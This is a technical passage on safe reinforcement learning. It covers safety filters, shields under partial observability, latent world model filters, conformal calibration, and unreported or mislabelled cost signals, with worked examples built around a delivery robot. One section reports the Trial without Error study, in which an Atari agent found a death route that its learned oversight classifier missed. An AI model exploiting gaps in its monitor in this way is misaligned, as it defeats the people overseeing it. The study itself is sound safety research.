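The simulated car in these tasks has more than 40 observed variables, far too many for a grid, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the safety value and the best fallback action. When the filter relied on the learned value alone, the agent had some violations, though fewer than with either unfiltered method. If the true value of a state is $-0.5$ and the network estimates $+0.2$, the filter will allow an action that leads there. Ordinary training does not bound such errors.

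The filter that had no violations also used a learned fallback policy, but its guarantee still held because it simulated the result before relying on the policy. If the fallback is bad, the simulated car fails to stop safely and the filter refuses more actions than necessary. As long as the simulator is accurate, an error in the network therefore reduces reward but not safety. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) presents a reachability filter that is learned without a model of the dynamics but that engineers can still verify.

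Learned values are especially hard to use as barrier functions. A barrier filter must compare actions that are all still safe, so the size of the value matters as well as its sign. Nakamura and colleagues found two causes of this difficulty. First, the margin often comes from a classifier trained on examples labelled "safe" or "failed", which gives nearly the same score to a state just outside failure and one far away, so the resulting value hardly changes until failure is close. Second, the network is trained mostly on the actions of a cautious safety policy but is then used to evaluate the actions of a policy meant to complete a task.

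They prove a bound on how steep the value can be. If the margin changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of distance between states, and one step of the dynamics stretches distances by at most a factor $L_f$, then the discounted safety value changes by at most

$$L_V \le L_\ell \max\left\{1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

per unit, provided $\gamma L_f < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. A smooth margin is thus enough for a smooth value when the theorem applies, but the bound does not show that the learned value is correct.

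Nakamura and colleagues trained a smoother margin from the same labels and mixed in data from the task policy. They tested it on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. With a last-moment filter, 38 per cent of attempts were both safe and successful, compared with 80 per cent with their filter. Their filter works from camera images and has no formal guarantee.

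Anisimov and colleagues certify the policy network, so that no filter has to run after deployment. They begin with a policy that is safe on one task and must learn another. For every state with an unsafe action, they calculate how far the network's weights can move before that action might score highest. Suppose the network scores the safe action "slow" at 2 and the unsafe action "fast" at 1. If each weight may move only within a small interval, the score for "slow" might fall no lower than 1.6 and the score for "fast" might rise no higher than 1.4. "Slow" still scores higher, so every network within those intervals is safe in that state. After each training update, the method moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

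On two kinds of grid world, including Frozen Lake, this preserved safety on the original task while the agent learned the new one. An agent trained with a standard method that only discouraged changes to important weights could forget the safe behaviour. The calculated ranges become looser in deeper networks, which leaves less room for learning. The certificate also assumes that the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, and it covers only the dangers of the original task, so it does not stop the agent from walking into a hole in the ice that exists only in the new task.

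## What happens to the guarantees when the agent cannot see the full state?

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ takes the true state as input, and a filter $\varphi(s,a)$ checks an action at the true state. A real robot has only camera images and sensor readings, and two different states can produce the same reading. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*. Their agent chooses actions from images, but a violation occurs when the true state lies in an unsafe set. They train a network on compressed images to work like a barrier function, and they note that the network has no formal guarantee because of partial observability.

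The delivery robot had to choose its corridor before it could see the floor. If it could see the floor clearly from the fork, it could go fast when the floor is dry and slow when it is wet, earning 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 per delivery with no unsafe crossings. Without that view, it earns 8 and reaches the 0.05 limit on unsafe crossings. Most sensors fall between these two cases. A robot that sees poorly may still get an accurate record of each wet crossing afterwards, so missing or wrong records are a separate problem.

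### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds observations to an MDP. In state $s$ the agent receives observation $z$ with probability $O(z \mid s)$, and it does not see $s$ itself. Its belief $b$ is the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'')\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

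The sum over $s$ in the numerator is the probability that the action leads to $s'$, and the factor $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that the belief summarises all the information the agent has. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and taking action $a$ with belief $b$ has an expected cost of $\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)$. A limit on expected cost means the same thing in this larger problem. However, even if the agent is only unsure whether a floor is wet or dry, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1 that the floor is wet. They can't all be listed in a linear program, and bounds on learning time that grow with the number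 of states no longer help.

Whether a situation is safe also depends on the agent's belief. Suppose a robot must leave a lift on one of two floors that look the same. The stairwell is to the left of the lift on one floor and to the right on the other. Each floor has a safe turn, so an analysis that works backwards from the stairwell would mark both states as safe. But a robot that considers the floors equally likely falls half the time, whichever way it turns. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its floor falls 1 per cent of the time. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* therefore defines safety for each pair of physical state and belief. It assumes that the agent sees its physical state and whether that state is safe, so the only hidden part is which of several tasks it faces.

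### A detector that misses some wet floors

Suppose the robot has a moisture detector at the fork. It reads "wet" for 95 per cent of wet floors and "dry" for the other 5 per cent, and it never reads "wet" for a dry floor. The probability that the floor is wet and the reading is "dry" is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability of any "dry" reading is 0.905, so after a "dry" reading the robot's belief that the floor is wet is 0.55 per cent. If it goes fast after every "dry" reading, it crosses a wet floor at speed once in 200 deliveries on average.

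This is a tenth of the limit on the average. But over a day of 20 deliveries, the chance of at least one wet crossing is 9.5 per cent, which exceeds a limit of 5 per cent of days and violates any almost-sure constraint. A filter that forbids every floor that might be wet must forbid the fast corridor after every reading, so the robot earns a reward of 6. A second detector with independent misses would reduce the belief that the floor is wet to about 0.03 per cent, but the floor might still be wet, so the filter would still forbid the corridor and the reward would stay at 6.

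A detector that signals its own failures is much more useful here. Asadi and colleagues describe sensors that give either the exact value or no reading at all. Suppose the detector gives no reading on 5 per cent of floors, wet and dry alike, and is otherwise correct. The robot can go slow whenever it has no reading, and the strict filter then reduces its performance very little.

| What the robot knows before it chooses | Rule | Average reward | Wet crossings per delivery |
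|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fast half the time | 8 | 0.05 |
| The state of the floor | Fast if dry | 9.6 | 0 |
| A reading that misses 5% of wet floors | Fast if "dry" | 9.62 | 0.005 |
| The same reading | Never risk a wet floor | 6 | 0 |
| A reading that is correct or absent | Fast if "dry" | 9.42 | 0 |

A limit on the average has the opposite weakness, because it lets the robot go fast on floors that it knows are wet. Wet floors that the robot fails to detect account for 0.005 of the permitted 0.05, which leaves 0.045 for deliberate fast crossings. The robot goes fast after 47 per cent of its "wet" readings and earns 9.8. A robot with perfect sight earns the same under this limit, because each permitted fast crossing of a wet floor adds 4 points, whether deliberate or not.

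*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) enforces a chance constraint from every belief the agent reaches. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot may go fast after a "dry" reading, when the risk is 0.55 per cent, but not after a "wet" one, when the risk is 100 per cent. The paper leaves open how to choose the limit for each step of a longer plan.

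### Errors with a known bound

In the braking example, the filter let a car at 10 metres per second coast for half a second if the wall was at least 15 metres away. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre and the speed reading by up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the car is moving at 11 metres per second, so it covers 5.5 metres while coasting and then needs $11^2/10 = 12.1$ metres to stop. It may also be 1 metre closer to the wall than the reading indicates, so the filter must require a reading of at least 18.6 metres. This restores the guarantee but adds 3.6 metres to the distance required for coasting.

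This works because the errors have a known bound and because full braking is the right fallback in every state the car might be in. The robot in the lift has no such fallback, since the turn that is safe on one floor leads into the stairwell on the other. The check must therefore find a single action that is safe in all the possible states, not just a safe action for each one.

### What no algorithm can compute

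Even with a complete model, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy avoids a set of bad observations forever with a probability above a given threshold. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) considers this undecidable problem and proves that if any policy exceeds the threshold, a policy with finite memory does too. A computer can therefore try finite-memory policies one after another and will eventually find one above the threshold if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever. Asadi and colleagues cite a similar result that no algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average reward in every POMDP.

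The safety question becomes decidable when the agent must avoid violations with probability 1. The answer then depends only on which states are possible, however unlikely they are, and $n$ states have a finite number of non-empty sets, $2^n-1$. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) lists the problem as EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time must grow exponentially with the size of the model.

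Rules about long-run behavior can be even harder to check. According to the same paper, it is undecidable whether an agent can ensure with probability 1 that it eventually stops visiting certain states for good. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that an algorithm can answer such questions in exponential time if it considers only policies with finite memory.

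Better sensors can also make these problems decidable. *Revelations* (2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent sometimes learns the true state. Asadi and colleagues require that this can happen at every step, and prove that an algorithm can then approximate the best long-run average reward, though it still needs exponential time in the worst case. Their class includes the detector that is either correct or silent, but not the one that misses wet floors, because none of that detector's readings proves that the floor is dry.

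### Shields that track every possible state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields from the set of states the agent might be in, which they call the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the set $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\}.$$

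The shield allows an action only if the agent can surely stay safe from every set of possible states that might follow. For the two floors, no turn passes this test, so the shield has to keep the robot out of the lift or make it find out the floor number first. Similarly, in one of the test tasks, an agent with limited sight must reach a door while a faster robot chases it. The agent may scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned, which reduces the number of possible states.

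The shield needs no probabilities, but its model must contain every transition that can happen. Extra transitions are harmless if the only aim is to avoid unsafe states. If the shield must also keep a target within reach, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen.

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks, using a standard learning algorithm and 5,000 episodes. Each episode could contain at most one violation. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

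| | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped it learn but did not keep it safe, because the set summarises what has happened so far and the agent still has to find out where its next action might lead. Removing the shield gradually preserved most of the safe behaviour, but the guarantee ends once the shield is off.

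Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large map into pieces and computes a shield for each. Each piece also includes the neighbouring states that the agent could step into, and the agent may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow. For a maze with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. For a pursuit task with more than 49,000 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 4,601 seconds.

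They prove that no action the combined shield allows can lead into an unsafe state, but this does not ensure that an allowed action always exists. If the robot might be in either of two pieces, and one piece's shield allows only a left turn while the other's allows only a right turn, the robot has no allowed action.

### Limiting average cost with a short memory

In a constrained POMDP, the agent acts on observations rather than the full state, and its expected cost must stay within a limit. The best policy may depend on everything the agent has observed. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) restrict the policy to the agent's last $l$ actions and last $l+1$ observations. They treat each window of actions and observations as one state of an ordinary constrained MDP and train the agent with a primal-dual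 method.

Dropping old observations is harmless only if they soon stop mattering. Suppose two agents have different histories $h$ and $h'$, and both then take the same action $a$ and receive the same observation $o$. The paper assumes filter stability, which requires their beliefs to move closer together:

$$\left\|b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o}\right\|_{TV} \le (1-\kappa)\left\|b^{h} - b^{h'}\right\|_{TV}.$$

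The distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With $\kappa = 0.5$, each step at least halves the disagreement. After $l$ shared steps, at most $(1-\kappa)^l$ of it remains. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that for rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the expected total reward or cost calculated from windows differs from the true one by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

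In the table, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the largest possible total cost is 10. The last column gives the number of windows for a task with five observations and four actions.

| Actions in the window | Bound on the error | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 16 million |
| 10 | 0.20 | 51 trillion |

To be sure of keeping the expected cost within a limit $d$, the designer has to train with the stricter limit $d - \delta(l)$. If $d = 1$, a window of 10 actions requires training with a limit of 0.8. With a window of 5 actions, the limit would be negative, so no policy could meet it. Some policy must also have an expected cost well below the limit, by more than $2\delta(l)$ if the limit is tightened. When beliefs converge slowly, the window has to be much longer. With $\kappa = 0.1$, bringing the error bound down to 0.2 takes a window of 66 actions.

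Filter stability fails when an old fact stays important. A robot that gives painkillers must track how many doses a patient received this morning, but if it stores only the last five hours, its evening observations may not reveal the number. A very informative sensor can also break the condition. Suppose one agent believes a floor is wet with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.001. If both then detect an alarm that is 100 times as likely on a wet floor, their beliefs rise to about 0.50 and 0.09, so the difference grows from 0.009 to 0.41. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, the condition holds when the state changes randomly enough compared with how much the observations reveal. They add that a weaker version, which requires beliefs to converge over several steps, would also suffice.

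The final theorem bounds the average loss of reward and the average violation over all policies from training. The bounds contain the window error, the error in estimating each policy's reward and cost, and a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ updates. Safe policies can offset unsafe ones in the average violation, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy alone. In an experiment on a 49-cell grid, both averages came closer to zero as the window grew longer. The experiment calculated each policy's value exactly, so it did not test how well the agent estimates values from experience.

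*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recent history instead of estimating a belief. A network predicts how likely each candidate action is to cause a violation soon, and the controller excludes actions whose predicted risk is too high. If every action is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The method was tested on simulated diabetes patients, whose meals the controller could not observe. Adults' blood glucose stayed in the target range 82 per cent of the time, 7.6 percentage points more than with a planner that used beliefs, and the computation took about a tenth of the time. Adolescents, however, had less hypoglycaemia with the planner. The method's safety depends on the accuracy of the risk predictions.

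### When the camera does not show the danger

In a POMDP, the engineer has at least listed the hidden states. Many robots instead learn a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how those numbers will change. If the images do not show something important, the latent state may leave it out. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a real robot arm.

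In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter that used both a colour and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that used only the colour camera failed in 85 per cent of trials. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the observations are not enough to determine whether the current state is safe. The colour-only filter often intervened while the wax was still cool enough, but the fallback policy it had learned usually left the pan on the hotplate.

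Accuracy scores understated the problem. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87 per cent of the colour images as safe or unsafe, and 97 per cent of the thermal images. But most of the images were safe, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly every image safe. Kim and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about its label. Colour images removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty and thermal images about 80 per cent.

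They then trained a world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour images. Using only the colour camera, the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its estimated mutual information was no higher than before, since the colour images contained no new information. It intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with the thermal camera. The extra training seems to have taught the robot that lifting the pan helps, but not exactly when to lift it.

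In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a failure probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

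### States that an encoder merges

A world model's encoder compresses images into numbers. If it turns two states into the same numbers, a filter that reads only those numbers must make the same decision about an action in both states. When the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, that decision is wrong in one of them, however well trained the filter is.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the resulting harm has no bound. The encoder keeps one coordinate, $x_1$, and drops another, $x_2$, which grows exponentially once it is above zero and never affects $x_1$. In a simple case, $x_1$ stays at 0 and the safety value is $h = 1 - x_1 - x_2$, which is negative in unsafe states. If $x_2$ starts at 0, the system remains safe forever. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and grows by about 10 per cent per second, the system becomes unsafe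 after 23 seconds and keeps getting worse. The encoder's output is the same in both cases. The world model also predicts that output perfectly, so a monitor that checks for prediction errors detects nothing.

A guarantee is possible when the dropped information can do only limited harm. Let $\phi(z)$ be a barrier function calculated from the encoder's output $z$. For each $z$, the designer chooses one reference state that produces it and makes sure that $\phi(z)$ does not exceed the true safety value there. Other reachable states with the same output may be less safe than the reference state. The largest such drop is the fiber defect $D(z)$, and $\bar D$ is its maximum over all outputs. Mootz and colleagues prove that

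$$h(x) \ge \phi(z) - D(z) \ge -\left(\frac{L\epsilon}{\alpha} + \bar D\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the model's prediction error, $L$ is the steepness of the barrier function and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the barrier condition lets $\phi$ fall. To turn this into a guarantee of safety, the designer has to add the amount in brackets to the barrier as a margin and check that the filter can still enforce it. If $x_2$ always stays between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ and the model is perfect, the filter must keep $x_1$ below 0.8 instead of 1.

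This margin is like the extra distance the car needs when its readings are inaccurate. A better speed sensor would reduce the car's margin, but a better camera does not reduce the fiber defect if the encoder still discards the same information. For linear systems, under some further conditions, Mootz and colleagues prove that the margin is finite exactly when the safety-relevant part of the state is detectable. Roughly, whatever the encoder drops must either fade on its own or affect what the encoder keeps. In tests with encoders for balancing a pole on a cart, the fiber defect indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the prediction error did not. A world model can therefore predict its own latent state very well and still be a poor basis for a safety filter.

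### What conformal calibration promises

An engineer who cannot calculate these margins can set the filter's threshold from examples. Conformal calibration needs a risk score for each action and a set of actions known to be unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the usual method. For a permitted miss rate $\delta$ and $n$ unsafe examples, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the examples' scores, where $k = \lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$ must be at least 1. The filter accepts only actions with scores below the threshold.

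The proof uses only the ranking of the scores. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order. The filter accepts it only if it ranks among the lowest $k$, which happens with probability at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta$. A poor score makes the filter refuse more safe actions, but the bound on misses still holds.

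Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice filters on 50 spills with a target of 12 per cent, for which this recipe would choose the sixth-lowest score. In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the arm spill rice 14 per cent of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the colour-only filter in 18 per cent. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other by making it block most pours, including harmless ones.

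The bound averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new actions. With 50 examples and a target of 12 per cent, a filter's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so a rate of 16 per cent would not be surprising. Stricter targets need more unsafe examples, at least 99 for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. The bound also applies to each unsafe proposal separately. If a robot's planner makes 50 unsafe proposals and the filter misses each one independently with a probability of 2 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that it accepts at least one.

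Calibration also assumes that the examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is doubtful when the examples come from random actions but the filter later checks a planner that looks for rewarding ones. A low overall miss rate can also hide a high one for a particular type of hazard. Mootz and colleagues calibrated a filter for a ball in a maze with one extra block in a random place. The filter accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15 per cent of those caused by the block, because the encoder had dropped the block from its output.

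### Measuring needless refusals

Since calibration gives every encoder the same bound on misses, encoders differ mainly in how many safe actions the filter has to reject. Mootz and colleagues measure this with recorded actions labeled "safe" or "unsafe". They group similar encoder outputs and similar actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

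Suppose the first cell holds 60 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second holds 30 safe and 5 unsafe, and the third holds 10 safe and 15 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the second and third cells to refuse all 20 unsafe actions. It then also refuses 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40 per cent. The general proof uses the same count to show that no such filter can refuse fewer safe actions without accepting an unsafe one from the data.

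In the maze, Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the second from one trained with them. The third was a separate encoder trained only to predict safety, while the planner kept using the original world model. They calibrated all three filters to miss 2 per cent of hazards. The last column covers only episodes in which the ball could reach the goal.

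| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached the goal in 72 per cent of these episodes, but over all episodes it hit a wall in 37 per cent and the block in 11 per cent. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6 per cent for walls and 1 per cent for the block. A second encoder could recover the block because it was visible in the images, but no encoder could have recovered the temperature of the wax, which the images did not show.

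The results come from one maze and one world model. The trained filters also blocked far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because their decisions could vary within a cell and they were allowed to miss some hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it fell from about 53 to 37 per cent when the number of groups of encoder outputs rose from 50 to 200, so encoders can be compared fairly only with the same number of groups.

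## What happens when unsafe events go unreported or are labelled wrongly?

Constrained policy optimization, PPO-Lagrangian and DOPE all use recorded costs to estimate how unsafe a policy is. Their guarantees therefore depend on a truthful record of what happened, whether or not the agent could see the state beforehand. Random errors that average to zero do little harm, because their effect shrinks with more data. Unreported accidents are worse because they always make the policy look safer than it is.

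Suppose the delivery robot's moisture sensor detects only 40 per cent of wet crossings, and the robot logs each missed one as a cost of 0. The always-fast policy then has an average recorded cost of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per delivery, so it appears to meet the limit of 0.05 even though its true cost is 0.1. More deliveries would not correct this error, because the estimate would converge to 0.04.

An engineer who knows the recording rate can correct for it by dividing the recorded cost by 0.4, which gives the true cost, or by lowering the limit on recorded cost from 0.05 to 0.02. The robot then goes fast half the time, as it should. The correction also magnifies random error, so the robot needs about 2.7 times as many deliveries to estimate its cost as accurately as it would if every event were recorded.

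If the recording rate is unknown, the log fits many different buildings.

| Floors that are wet | Wet crossings recorded | Recorded cost of always-fast | True cost | Fast deliveries the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

No algorithm can distinguish these buildings using only the log. A lower bound on the recording rate helps because it gives an upper bound on the true cost. If the engineer is sure that the sensor catches at least a quarter of wet crossings, the true cost is at most 0.16, and the robot can safely go fast on 31 per cent of deliveries.

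False alarms reduce reward but not safety. A sensor that detects every wet floor but also reports one dry floor in ten as wet gives the fast corridor a recorded cost of 0.19. The robot therefore uses that corridor on only 26 per cent of deliveries and earns a reward of 7.05 instead of 8.

A shield or braking filter computed from a model does not use cost reports, so missing reports do not weaken it. An agent that copies a mentor's actions does not need cost reports either. All other methods need a source of labels.

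### A person who blocks actions

The most direct source of labels is a person who watches the agent and stops it in time. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. At every step, the person saw the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to favour blocking harmless actions over letting dangerous ones through.

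Each game had one kind of catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001, or 100 deaths per million frames.

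An early version of the Road Runner classifier kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames and then failed. Dying at the right moment in this game lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual ways of dying, but the agent eventually found one in a corner of the screen that looked unlike the classifier's training data. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

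The classifier was trained on the behaviour of an inexperienced agent but then applied to an agent that kept changing. Learning also pushes the agent towards unsafe actions that the classifier misses. If the agent can gain points by dying in 100 different ways and the classifier detects 99 of them, the penalties discourage those 99 while the points reinforce the remaining one. The classifier's accuracy on old data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person resume labelling, using new data, as the agent's behaviour changes.

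Wrong labels also contributed to the problem. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames in the 20,000-frame training set, then retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The blocking has to continue after training, because agents that were only penalised for catastrophes never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agents seem to have forgotten the penalty because they stopped experiencing it once they avoided the forbidden zone. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

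The main obstacle to wider use is the person's time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$\text{time} = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would have a $\rho$ of about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A person therefore has to watch for longer if the agent is safer at the start. The person must also be able to see the danger coming and avert it at the last moment, which was possible for the catastrophes in these games but is not possible for a car that is already too close to a wall.

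### Questions between episodes

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) let the agent request safety labels after an episode ends, so nobody has to answer in real time. Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that must include the true one. It discards any rule that contradicts a label it receives. The agent takes an action only if the action is safe under every remaining rule or if it is following the known safe policy.

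Suppose the fast corridor is safe up to some unknown humidity limit, and the robot can measure the current humidity at the fork. The labels so far are "safe" at 30 per cent and "unsafe" at 70 per cent. Between these values, the rules consistent with the labels disagree, so the robot takes the slow corridor. If it measures 50 per cent on some delivery, it can ask afterwards whether the fast corridor would have been safe. Either answer halves the uncertain range without the robot having entered the fast corridor.

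SABRE temporarily replaces the task's reward with a reward for reaching states where the rules disagree, and trains the agent to find them using only actions already known to be safe. Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, and that with high probability its final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one. The bound on the number of labels grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the number of episodes grows at least as $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the bound on labels but requires at least ten times as many episodes. In a small test with episodes of five steps, the agent took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met.

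The proof requires every label to be correct. Suppose the true threshold is 50 per cent humidity and somebody labels 60 per cent as safe by mistake. SABRE discards every rule with a threshold below 60, including the true one. The robot then goes fast between 50 and 60 per cent, and SABRE never requests another label in that range because the remaining rules all classify it as safe. Requesting few labels also leaves few chances to detect a wrong one. The same failure occurs if the true rule was never among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation.

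### One label for a whole run

Judging single actions is tedious, and people often find it easier to say whether a whole run was acceptable. The algorithm must then work out which steps were to blame. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to label a run, or a segment of one, as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Low and Kumar's approach, described earlier, multiplies the estimated safety of all the steps, but such a product shrinks towards zero in long runs and makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment. If a pair occurs $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the estimated probability that it is safe is

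$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

and the pair gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

This rule can assign a cost to safe states. Suppose every delivery passes the reception desk, and a wet floor elsewhere makes 60 of the first 100 deliveries unsafe. The estimate for the desk is 40/100, or 0.4, so passing it gets a cost of 1. If 270 of the next 300 deliveries are safe, the estimate rises to 310/400, or about 0.78, and the cost drops to 0.

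If the labels are truthful, an unsafe state is never mistaken for a safe one, because it never occurs in a segment labelled "safe". The estimated cost is therefore never below the true cost, so a policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. Chirra and colleagues prove this when the labelled data include every state-action pair.

The guarantee disappears when the evaluator overlooks accidents, and this can happen abruptly. If the evaluator notices 60 per cent of wet crossings, most still occur in runs labelled "unsafe", so each gets the correct cost of 1. If the evaluator notices only 40 per cent, most occur in runs labelled "safe", so each gets a cost of 0 and the robot would always go fast.

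The algorithm limits the number of questions by showing the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In seven of eleven simulated tasks, it earned roughly 80 per cent or more of the reward of the best PPO-Lagrangian run, which had access to the true cost. A program with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so the tests did not include human mistakes. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every state, which removes much of the saving in labelling effort.

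Chirra and colleagues assume that the limit is known. In *TraCeS* (2026), Low, Gong and Kumar drop this assumption as well, so the evaluator only accepts or rejects a run according to a standard that the agent never sees. They assume that a violation cannot be undone, so if the evaluator accepts the first 20 steps of a run and rejects the first 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40.

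As in Low and Kumar's method, a network gives each step a factor $\hat p_t$, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. To make at least a share $q$ of runs acceptable, they use $-\log \hat p_t$ as a cost and train with the ordinary constraint

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t -\log \hat p_t\right] \le -\log q.$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this constraint is at least as strict as the original requirement. It can be much stricter. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the network assigns a 99.9 per cent probability of being acceptable to 95 per cent of runs and a 0.1 per cent probability to the rest. About 95 per cent of runs are acceptable, which meets the original requirement, but the cost is 0.35, above the limit of 0.105. The guarantee also depends on the network's estimates being accurate for the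 policy in use.

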